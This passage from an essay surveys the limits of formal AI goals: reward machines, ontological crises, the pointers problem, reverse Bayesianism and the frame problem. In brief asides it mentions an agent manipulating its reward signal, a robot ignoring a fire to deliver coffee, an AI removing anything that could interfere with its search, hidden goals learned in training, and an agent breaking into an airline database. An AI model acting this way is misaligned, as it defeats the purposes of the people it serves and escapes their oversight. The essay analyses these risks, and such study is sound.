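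However, a formula can express a distinction that discounted rewards can't. Suppose the goal is "never spill" and a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of spilling at each step. If it runs forever it will almost certainly spill, so the formula gives it a score of 0, the same as a far clumsier robot, while a robot that never spills scores 1. With a penalty of 1 per spill and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first robot's expected discounted penalty is only 0.00001. Discounted value changes smoothly as the risk shrinks to zero, so it can't reproduce the jump from 0 to 1. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

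Changing how the agent adds up its rewards can close part of this gap. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) left open whether reward machines could capture temporal-logic goals if the agent maximised its long-run average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that they can, in the sense that the policies with the highest average reward also best satisfy the original formula. Plain reward functions can't do this in general, even when the designer knows every transition probability.

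Later work extends the languages further. An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. This means it can't check that deliveries match orders when the number of orders is unlimited. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this restriction by building reward machines on a language with its own memory. *Do It for HER* (2026) adds arithmetic and data structures to temporal logic. No algorithm can decide some questions that arise in the full language, so the paper identifies a more manageable part that still covers most goals of practical interest.

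### One notation or every notation

These results count against particular notations, above all the single Markov reward, not against formal goals in general. To prove that a reward can't express a task, someone has to define the task exactly, and every example above has such a definition in some other formal language. Even without memory, two rewards together can express the two-desk task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of policies that fix one action per state. For the desks, one reward can measure left placements at A minus those at B, adjusted for the number of visits, and a second can measure the reverse. If we require both to be at least 0, only the two matching policies pass.

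Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to the form of a sentence, and the preferences it stands for to the sentence's meaning. A meaning that one language can't convey may be easy to state in another. Languages also differ in how easily a machine can compute with them, which is largely why Markov reward became standard.

Every language with finite expressions leaves some goals out, because there are more possible utility functions over infinitely many outcomes than there are finite expressions. Some of those functions are also uncomputable. But English sentences are finite too, so this is no reason to prefer ordinary language. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems in ethics to raise a different worry, that some of our moral requirements contradict one another, which no choice of notation would fix.

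The limits matter more for the idea that an advanced AI must maximise a utility function. A system that obeys a cap on average spills, or gives safety absolute priority, has a completely formal goal but doesn't maximise the expected value of any single number. Someone can therefore specify an AI's goals formally without building a utility maximiser.

A designer who picks a language too limited to express the intended goal gets a capable system with the wrong goal. The robot with the blocked desk keeps earning as much reward as it can and leaves the cups on different sides. Learning the reward from examples doesn't necessarily prevent this because, as Skalse and Abate point out, most reward-learning algorithms assume a single Markov reward, and more data can't correct that assumption if it is wrong. A reward model that scores a chatbot's whole reply is less restricted because the score can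 depend on how the words fit together, but the score is still a single number.

A richer language also leaves open what its basic terms refer to. A reward machine for coffee needs a labelling function, which maps each state of the world to the statements that are true of it, such as "the user has coffee". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that without a suitable labelling function, reward machines can't represent even Markov tasks, and proposes a version that needs no separate one. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and grounds them in vision. Such a design can keep the order of events in readable symbols and use a learned network to detect whether there is coffee on the desk.

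## When the concepts in a goal stop fitting the world

A goal can be easy to state in a formal language and still fail later, because its terms belong to a particular model of the world. "The user has coffee" makes sense only in a model that contains users and coffee. If a system adopts a better model that contains different things, its utility function may not be defined for the outcomes it now predicts. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.

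### A machine that makes diamonds

Happiness is a poor test case for this problem, because people disagree about what it is under any model. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, uses a much clearer goal. The task is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as possible, with no practical limit on computing power. The program's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The entry calls this a difficult open problem, so the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle to giving a machine a goal.

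Suppose programmers who know chemistry but no nuclear physics write the utility function. The basic items in their machine's model are atoms, each recorded with an element type and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The function counts the carbon records that list exactly four other carbon atoms. When the machine runs experiments whose results this model can't explain, it adopts a model built from quantum fields. The new model has no atom records, so the function has nothing to count.

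What happens next depends on how the programmers handled a case they never expected. If the function stops with an error, the machine can't compare plans and is helpless. If the function returns 0, the machine remains capable but behaves strangely. Say it gives the new physics a probability of 0.9999 and the old physics 0.0001, and let D(a) be the amount of diamond that action a would produce if the old physics were true. Then:

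EU(a) = 0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × D(a)

The first term is the same for every action, so the machine picks the action with the highest D(a). It plans as if the physics it has almost ruled out were certain, and its choices don't depend on how much diamond it would make under the physics it believes.

The programmers would prefer the machine to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to keep pursuing its goal. Even this requires a decision about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six, but some have seven or eight, and the chemists' definition doesn't settle whether those count because the chemists who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons. It leaves readers to define "bound" for a quantum system, provided that the definition doesn't give the highest score to something we wouldn't recognise as diamond.

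Decisions about neutrons hardly matter to us, but similar decisions about people would. If a machine's task is to protect people and its model treats people as basic items, switching to a better model made of cells and brain regions raises the question of whether an embryo or a simulated brain counts as a person. A handwritten function can also lose its inputs without the machine discovering new physics, because a learning system may reorganise its own representation of the world, as Millidge pointed out about paperclips.

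### Translating the old utility function

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining utility on the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, for example, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, the signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. He therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁.

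Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to the next with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, which is specific to that action. The next state then determines the probability of each observation, given by a matrix A.

De Blanc connects the models with a mapping φ, which turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

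U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

The sum runs over the old states o, and φ(o | s) is the weight that the mapping gives to o. The remaining problem is to choose φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are named, and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. He also introduces a second mapping, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one, which needn't be an exact inverse of φ.

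A good pair of mappings lets either model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The old model should also give about the same observations for a translated state. In symbols:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

The same should hold with the models swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A program then adjusts both mappings to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

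He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five locations. The table shows the best mapping from 10 runs of the program. The third column gives the translated utility of each location. The last column applies the same mapping to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing at old location 2.

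| New location | Corresponding old location | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal weight | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the right end looks different from everywhere else, so a goal about sensory inputs would have given the same answer. The last column better shows what happens when no sensor can identify the goal. New location 3 gets half the value of the original goal because the mapping splits it between two old locations, regardless of what the designer wanted.

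Even "the right end" is ambiguous. In the old model, the right end and the fourth location from the left were the same state, so the utility function had one number for both. In the new model they are different places. De Blanc mentions that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step from the end because the corridor is longer than in its old model. The old function can't rule this out. The mapping rules it out by favouring matches between states that look and behave alike. That is reasonable for corridors, but less so where a goal depends on something that barely affects prediction, such as whether coffee belongs to the user or a neighbour, since both coffees look, smell and pour the same.

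De Blanc also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for one class of models, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. The program found several local optima, meaning mappings that no small change improves, so a different run can produce a different translation and perhaps a different goal. For practical use, he suggests that programmers specify a family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. The function would then be defined for every model in the family, but the agent might still need a model outside it.

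### The pointers problem

An AI that works for someone has to reconcile its own model of the world with that person's from the start. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls the difficulty of connecting the two the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* treats a person as a utility maximiser whose utility depends on latent variables, which a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, we care about trees, cars and other people, which we infer from the light that reaches our eyes.

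We also care about how things really are. If someone hopes that a missing friend is living happily, a false report wouldn't fulfil that hope, even if they believed it for life. Yet the hope uses concepts from that person's own model, and some of these may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts and wants them to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI that adopts this person's model will make poor predictions, but if it keeps its own model, the utility function may have no inputs.

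This problem affects any method of learning what people want. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People will rank a world lower if its news shows mass graves, but they will miss massacres that no picture shows, so the AI may learn that they prefer massacres to go unreported. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they will have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions won't fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval farmer's. The AI could also watch how people behave, but our choices have no effect on most people we will never meet, so they give no evidence of how much we value those people's happiness.

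Wentworth regards pointers as the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but doesn't think they always fail. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. An alien or an AI with a very different model would have reason to notice it, because examining one tree helps predict others. The same is true of coffee, and language models have picked up such everyday concepts from text.

Ghosts remain a hard case for a translation rule like de Blanc's. Two people who care about ghosts may respond differently when they stop believing in them. One may decide that honouring the dead was what mattered all along, while the other may drop the concern. If both had the same old model of the world and now have the same new one, a rule that uses only the structure of the models must translate their goals in the same way, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

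### Small worlds and growing awareness

Decision theorists face a version of this problem. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how consistent choices could reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities, but he applied the theory only to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs from Savage to explain that you can always look before you leap in a small world, while a large world has some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

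Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, wrote "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and thought that selecting them might be a matter of judgement and experience. In his picnic example, a person can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit, and prefers the suit. If owning the suit counts as an outcome, its value seems to change when the person learns that the picnic won't be near water. Savage therefore treats buying the suit as an act. The outcomes are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket. So a utility function has a stable meaning only after someone has described the outcomes in enough detail, and the theory doesn't supply the descriptions.

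In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. On Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to start with gut feelings, work out what they would believe after every possible piece of news, and revise those beliefs until they were consistent. Nobody can do this for news they can't imagine. Binmore gives the example of Newton, whom we don't blame for failing to consider that speeds near that of light don't simply add up.

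Later work addresses what should happen when a new possibility does turn up. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the set of possible states from the acts and consequences a person knows about. Each state specifies which consequence every act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Their examples include Columbus, who could have allowed for shipwreck or for reaching India but not for a new continent.

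Karni and Vierø add two main conditions to the usual axioms. The discovery must not change how the person ranks lotteries over the old consequences, and it must not change preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that the probabilities of the old states must then stay in the same ratios to one another. This is called "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary Bayesian learning rules out states and divides their probability proportionally among the rest, whereas here the probabilities of the old states shrink proportionally to make room for new ones.

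For example, the coffee robot can take a cup from the machine in the hall or make instant coffee, which has a utility of 0.75. It believes that coffee from the machine will be hot with probability 0.6 and lukewarm with probability 0.4, with utilities of 1 and 0.5. It therefore chooses the machine:

EU(machine) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

Then the robot learns that the machine sometimes runs out of beans and serves a drink made from chicory root. If it gives this a probability of 0.1, the old possibilities share the other 0.9 in the same ratio of 3 to 2, which makes them 0.54 and 0.36. Let v be the utility of chicory:

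EU(machine) = 0.54 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.1 × v = 0.72 + 0.1v

The machine is now the better choice only if v is above 0.3. Some users like chicory nearly as much as coffee and others would pour it away, but the old utility function does not distinguish between them. A programmer could have set a default utility of 0 for every unlisted outcome, but then chicory would score the same as no drink, and so would a cup that explodes and scalds the user.

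Karni and Vierø prove that the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old consequences. The choices a person makes after becoming aware of a new consequence determine its value. This works for people, who can usually say whether they like chicory once they have tried it. A machine that gets its preferences from a written function has no basis for valuing a new consequence until somebody extends the function.

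The theory doesn't determine the figure of 0.1 either. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't tell people which probabilities to start with, so theirs is no worse off. That is fair about probabilities, but counting cups lets the robot correct a bad estimate of 0.1 and can't help it correct a bad value of v. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and assign a utility to such unknown consequences. A cautious designer might want such a number, but it describes an attitude to surprises in general and doesn't give the value of chicory when it arrives.

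In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) conclude from counterexamples that even the ratios needn't always stay fixed, so reverse Bayesianism can't be a general requirement of rationality. It could fail for the robot. A machine that runs out of beans may be badly maintained, so the discovery could reasonably make lukewarm coffee more likely relative to hot.

Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish expansion, in which someone becomes aware of a possibility that no old one covered, from refinement, in which an old possibility divides into several. Chicory is an example of expansion. Learning that hot coffee may be decaffeinated is a refinement, and the robot's utility of 1 for "hot coffee" doesn't determine how to score regular and decaffeinated coffee separately. Steele and Stefánsson don't try to answer that question, because they take a person's basic values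 as given and leave the analysis of values to others.

One of their examples nevertheless suggests how a goal can survive such discoveries. A conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. It hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants instead. If it does, she needs no new value, because that makes the moth a pest and she already wants to eradicate pests. A utility function that scored only "cactus gone" and "cactus thriving" would have no score for this outcome. General terms such as "pest" cover more unforeseen outcomes than a list does, but they require some way of deciding what counts as a pest.

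### Demski's case for valuing events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski traces part of the problem to the idea that utility is assigned to complete worlds. He opposes reductive utility, the view that utility is a computable function of the universe's full physical configuration. If the universe is made of quarks and we care about beauty, the function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks, and someone has to replace that detector when physicists stop describing the universe in terms of quarks.

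Demski's main technical objection is to computability. A program that computes a utility to within some margin of error has to stop after reading a finite part of the description of a world. Suppose a button is worth 10 if you ever push it and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day you push the button and 0 on every other day. If a program reads the string of all zeros and stops after n digits with an answer close to −10, it must give the same answer for a string with n zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10. So no program can compute this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

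His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, probabilities and values apply to events, such as "the user has coffee", and there needn't be any complete worlds underneath. Someone can always add detail to an event. The values have to fit together by averaging. If A and B can't both happen, then:

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

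This helps with changes of ontology because tables, coffee and quarks have equal standing as things the agent infers from experience. When the agent learns about quarks, it adds new events but needn't drop the event "the user has coffee" or its value. But the averaging rule only partly determines the values of the new events. If hot coffee has a value of 1 and is equally likely to be regular or decaffeinated, the two kinds could be worth 1 each, or 1.4 and 0.6.

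The framework also handles the button, since the agent needs only a current expectation. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to pushing on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pushing at once has a utility of 10, so the agent pushes. These calculations need only simple arithmetic, although no program can compute the underlying utility function on worlds.

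Demski calls the argument orthodox because it keeps Bayesian expected value and drops only the assumption that utility is a function of worlds. He would prefer to go further and use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims, including mathematical ones, that nobody has settled yet. An agent could then revise its expectations in any way that others can't easily exploit. He admits that if delay has benefits, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it eventually, and he counts this as an alignment problem.

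### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the ontology problem is real, but argued that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. She argued that it isn't sufficient because Demski doesn't specify the language of the events or how their values change with observation, and proves nothing about how well the resulting agent would perform. The two possible pairs of values for regular and decaffeinated coffee are a small example of what is missing.

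Kosoy argues that this isn't necessary, because a utility function can apply to the world as described in everyday, large-scale terms. The agent learns microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how that large-scale world behaves. Every detailed hypothesis must then fit the ontology in which people defined the goal, so the goal always has the inputs it needs. Like de Blanc's mapping, this connects each new model to the old one, but the requirement applies from the start, before any crisis. Kosoy also cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that replaces single probabilities with sets of them, as a solution that keeps utility functions, but concedes that it has significant caveats.

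Kosoy doubts that we need utility functions like the one for the button, because they are discontinuous and an agent with such a function may have no best policy. If pushing on day t were worth 10 − 1/t and never pushing were still worth −10, waiting another day would always be better, but never pushing would be worst. Kosoy also shows that Demski's calculation can be impossible to carry out. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n exactly when the program halts after n steps. We can simulate this process one day at a time, but no computer can calculate the probability that the agent ever pushes, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt.

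Kosoy has the stronger case on computability. Demski later called the contrast in his post a "false dichotomy" and explained that he had combined computability with separate points about defining beliefs and utilities on events. A person could reject defining utilities on complete worlds and still want every utility to be computable.

Their disagreement about ontology is harder to settle. Demski doubts that human values fit any fixed set of large-scale concepts. He imagines combining the values of a classical economist, who talks about individuals and their pleasures, with those of a hippie, who talks about good and bad energy. The two accounts are mostly about different things, so averaging them wouldn't work, and deciding how they fit together takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy replies that people are only partly coherent and that their preferences change over time.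 In Kosoy's view, an AI should learn how those preferences change as a fact about people, and shouldn't expect a theory of rationality to reconcile the economist with the hippie.

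## Tasks outside the frame in which a goal was written

A system can run into trouble even while every concept in its goal still makes sense, because it may face a task that nobody had in mind when they wrote the goal. Several critics of utility maximisation argue that a system cannot act well on tasks beyond the fixed frame in which people stated its goal. Their arguments differ, but most of them rely on something like these premises:

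- A goal stated in a fixed frame gives scores only to outcomes that the frame can describe.
- Tasks in the open world depend on things that people leave out of any frame they write in advance.
- The system cannot widen its frame without outside help.

A robot that cannot act well outside its frame may be helpless, or it may competently do the wrong thing. Suppose the kitchen curtains catch fire while the coffee robot is filling a cup. If the frame limits the robot's model of the world, so that the model doesn't include fire, the robot can't predict what its actions will do and may drive into the flames or simply stop. If the frame limits only its goal, so that its model includes fire but its utility function still scores only coffee, it will plan a safe route around the flames and deliver the cup without raising the alarm.

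The coffee function also shows that the premise about scores can be false. It gives a score of 0 to every outcome without coffee, including those in which the house burns down, although its author never thought about fire.

### From a success criterion to a plain request

The forum post *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* starts from a design with an explicit frame. In a passage the post quotes, Bostrom imagines a programmer who writes a formal criterion of success and leaves most of the work to an AI, which searches until it finds a solution that meets the criterion. The solution may be something nobody wanted, and the AI may do damage during the search, for example by getting rid of anything that could interfere with it.

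The post compares this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 that was already good at writing software from plain-language descriptions. Its users don't write a formal criterion, so they can't get one wrong. The post concludes that an ordinary request for a program won't lead to either of Bostrom's catastrophes. It accepts that there are other dangers, such as a hidden goal that a model picks up in training.

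According to the post, early writers on AI risk expected a utility maximiser partly because they could hardly imagine general intelligence in any other form. Researchers now partly understand how language models work, and it looks quite different from utility maximisation. Small models, for example, learn to check whether the current string of text appeared earlier and, if so, to continue it the same way, which doesn't involve scoring possible worlds.

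This is good evidence that a capable system doesn't need a formal criterion for each task. The conclusion about safety is too strong, because people who ask for something in plain words still leave out most of what they care about. The post also gives no argument that a system with a formal criterion would fail at other tasks. Bostrom's programmer could write a new criterion for every job, so the frame would be fixed only within each job.

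### The frame problem

The worry about fixed frames comes largely from a technical problem in logic-based AI that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, illustrates the problem with a lamp. Pressing a switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. People take for granted that pressing the switch doesn't change the owner, but a program that reasons by logical proof can't use this fact until someone states it.

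The number of such statements grows quickly. If the coffee robot has 20 actions and tracks 100 facts, and each action changes two of them, its programmers need 40 statements about what changes and 1,960 about what doesn't. They can instead write one rule for each fact, listing everything that can change it, and assume that it otherwise stays the same. The robot then needs only 100 rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved", though a full solution also has to deal with simultaneous actions, chance and indirect effects.

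Philosophers took up the wider question of how a system can tell what is relevant to a decision without first examining everything it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot is supposed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

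All three robots have the right goal, so a better utility function wouldn't help them. The frame problem is about prediction and planning, and it supports the conclusion that a system will be helpless.

Researchers have since put the problem to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates it as a prompt in ordinary language. *ProRAC* (2025), which proposes a method for reasoning about actions, traces typical errors of language models to the frame problem and two related ones. The ramification problem concerns indirect effects, such as the bomb moving with the wagon. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to succeed. *ProRAC*'s tests included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Their mistakes show that the difficulty had not disappeared, but an occasional wrong answer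 is a much smaller problem than a robot that never finishes thinking.

### Why AlphaZero doesn't want to leave the chessboard

A system might also stay inside its frame because it has no reason to leave. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, make this argument about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. They use a standard philosophical model of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Their argument has four premises:

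- Beliefs alone cannot cause an action.
- Experience can correct a belief but not a desire, so an agent's new desires must come from its existing desires or from outside.
- A desire cannot produce another desire that is broader than itself.
- AlphaZero desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position.

It follows that AlphaZero will never come to want anything beyond the board by itself, however well it plays.

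Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it combines with the belief that salad is nearby to produce a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire produces only desires to make particular moves. If it wanted to win chess matches, a more productive desire, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

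The argument has a problem with its own definition of desire, which implies that an agent that desires a winning position should do anything it believes will lead to one. If AlphaZero learned that a bribe would make its opponent blunder, it should offer the bribe. It never does, but it can't represent a bribe and can only make legal moves. The limits of its model and actions explain its behaviour at least as well as a narrow desire does, and designers can extend both without changing its goal.

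The argument also does not count against formal goals in general. Jebari and Lundborg classify "maximize the number of paperclips" as a very productive desire, because almost anything in the world could help or hinder it. A goal can therefore be simple, formal and fixed and still guide behaviour in almost any situation.

Jebari and Lundborg also allow broad desires to come from outside the system, through a programmer or natural selection. Training on human text may be another source. Predicting the next word is about as narrow a task as winning at chess, but the text comes from people pursuing many different aims, and further training teaches the model to carry out requests. Jebari and Lundborg write that an AI trained on chess would need new loss functions before it could play Tetris. A language model can write a recipe and then a computer program without new loss functions. This is consistent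 with their thesis, since the breadth came from outside. But it makes the thesis less reassuring, because they rule out only one route to general agency, in which a narrow system broadens its own desires.

### A formula for intelligence in every environment

The clearest case of a fixed goal without a fixed task comes from a formula. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. Let π be an agent and μ an environment that sends it observations and rewards. The agent's expected total reward is:

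V(π, μ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ] ≤ 1

Its intelligence is a weighted sum of these totals:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it earns high rewards in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

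AIXI, Hutter's universal agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate the complexity K of every environment. AIXI's goal is always to maximise reward, but the environment determines whether reward comes from winning a game, making coffee or something else, so a fixed formal goal doesn't logically confine an agent to one kind of task.

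Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this measure assumes an agent that already has a goal, whereas in their view general intelligence starts with working out what the problem is. They argue that a goal that covered everything wouldn't help, because any action that served one part of it would work against another. The formula does leave out the work of identifying a problem, but this shows that the definition is incomplete, not that a system with a given goal would fail at an unfamiliar task. A system that works out that the café is closed and that the user might accept tea is also identifying a problem, and it can do so in pursuit of a goal it already has.

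### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from open environments

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith objected to the formula in 2021. They argued that μ is static, so it can't describe a predator following its prey through changing surroundings, and that adding up rewards step by step can't reproduce the rewards that even a fruit fly encounters. Neither objection succeeds, because μ gives the probability of each new observation and reward given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. It can therefore describe prey that dodges and rewards that depend on the whole past.

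Their main argument is about mathematical models in general:

- A model, whether people write it or a computer learns it, covers a fixed set of variables.
- Organisms, conversations and traffic are complex systems, in which new variables and new kinds of interaction keep appearing.
- No model can therefore stay accurate in an environment that such systems shape.
- Computers can act only on the basis of models.

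Some writers have concluded that no machine could match even an insect's intelligence in an open environment. A missile-defence system can work because Newton's laws describe incoming missiles with a small, fixed set of variables. By contrast, a self-driving car may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball, a combination missing from its training data.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins half the rounds shrinks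 by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If every player starts with $100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

They argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. Developers estimate how well a model will do from its performance on a sample of data, and the estimate is reliable only if future data come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings keep changing, so the future distribution will always differ from the training distribution.

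Two lines of arithmetic described the gamble completely, so it is a poor example of something mathematics can't handle. Landgrebe and Smith grant that it is much simpler than a real complex system. But then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, and the argument must rest on some other property of complex systems. Having no guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. People learn from the past too, without any guarantee that the future will resemble it.

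In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's book, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically. It may mean that nobody currently knows a method, or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker one. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and they offer nothing comparable.

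Rapaport also doubts that a machine needs a complete model. Every model leaves things out, and an agent that tried to take account of everything could not act. We drive with very incomplete models of traffic. A self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if some were of a new kind. The reply in the 2026 paper is that language models are indeed partial models, but that no model can capture the total behaviour of a human mind. That may be true, but a machine can be useful or dangerous without reproducing a human mind.

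### Conversation and flight bookings, five years on

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith gave conversation as an example of something machines could not learn. They argued that a model trained on recorded conversations would fail in the next conversation or one soon after, in a way that showed it could not meet basic human expectations. They also noted that, more than fifty years after the first chatbots, programs still couldn't book a room or a flight without extra effort from the customer.

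The prediction about conversation has failed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) says that users can now have long, deep conversations with a language model on practically any topic, and that its answers are virtually indistinguishable from those of a very knowledgeable person. Heylighen has no wish to exaggerate what machines can do, since the paper argues that fears of an all-powerful AI are overblown. Models still make mistakes in conversation, as people do, but the prediction was that machines could not converse at all in the ordinary sense.

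The remark about bookings described the chatbots of 2021 and is just as outdated. Filling in an airline's booking form is easier than the debugging that Simon Willison's agent did unattended in 2026. Schneier and Raghavan's worry about flights is the opposite of Landgrebe and Smith's. The chatbots of 2021 were helpless outside their scripts, while Schneier and Raghavan imagine an agent that breaks into an airline's database. That agent is good at getting seats but has a poor sense of what the request allowed.

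Landgrebe and Smith now rely partly on audits that cast doubt on what AI benchmarks measure, though they acknowledge that flawed tests don't prove machines incapable. They describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. They also make a new prediction that tests with fresh material will reveal machines' limits, because machines can't handle token sequences missing from their training data.

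Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Heylighen calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different 500-word answers. Training data can contain only a tiny fraction of these, so almost every long conversation includes sequences absent from the data. Landgrebe and Smith may mean sequences that differ in kind from anything in the data. That claim would be more interesting, but to make it testable they would have to specify how different the sequences must be.

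### Who decides what is relevant?

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) derives a similar limit from biology, adapting Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. An algorithm's small world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, all of which are exactly defined. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems have no exact definition. On this view, an algorithm can't switch frames because it has only one.

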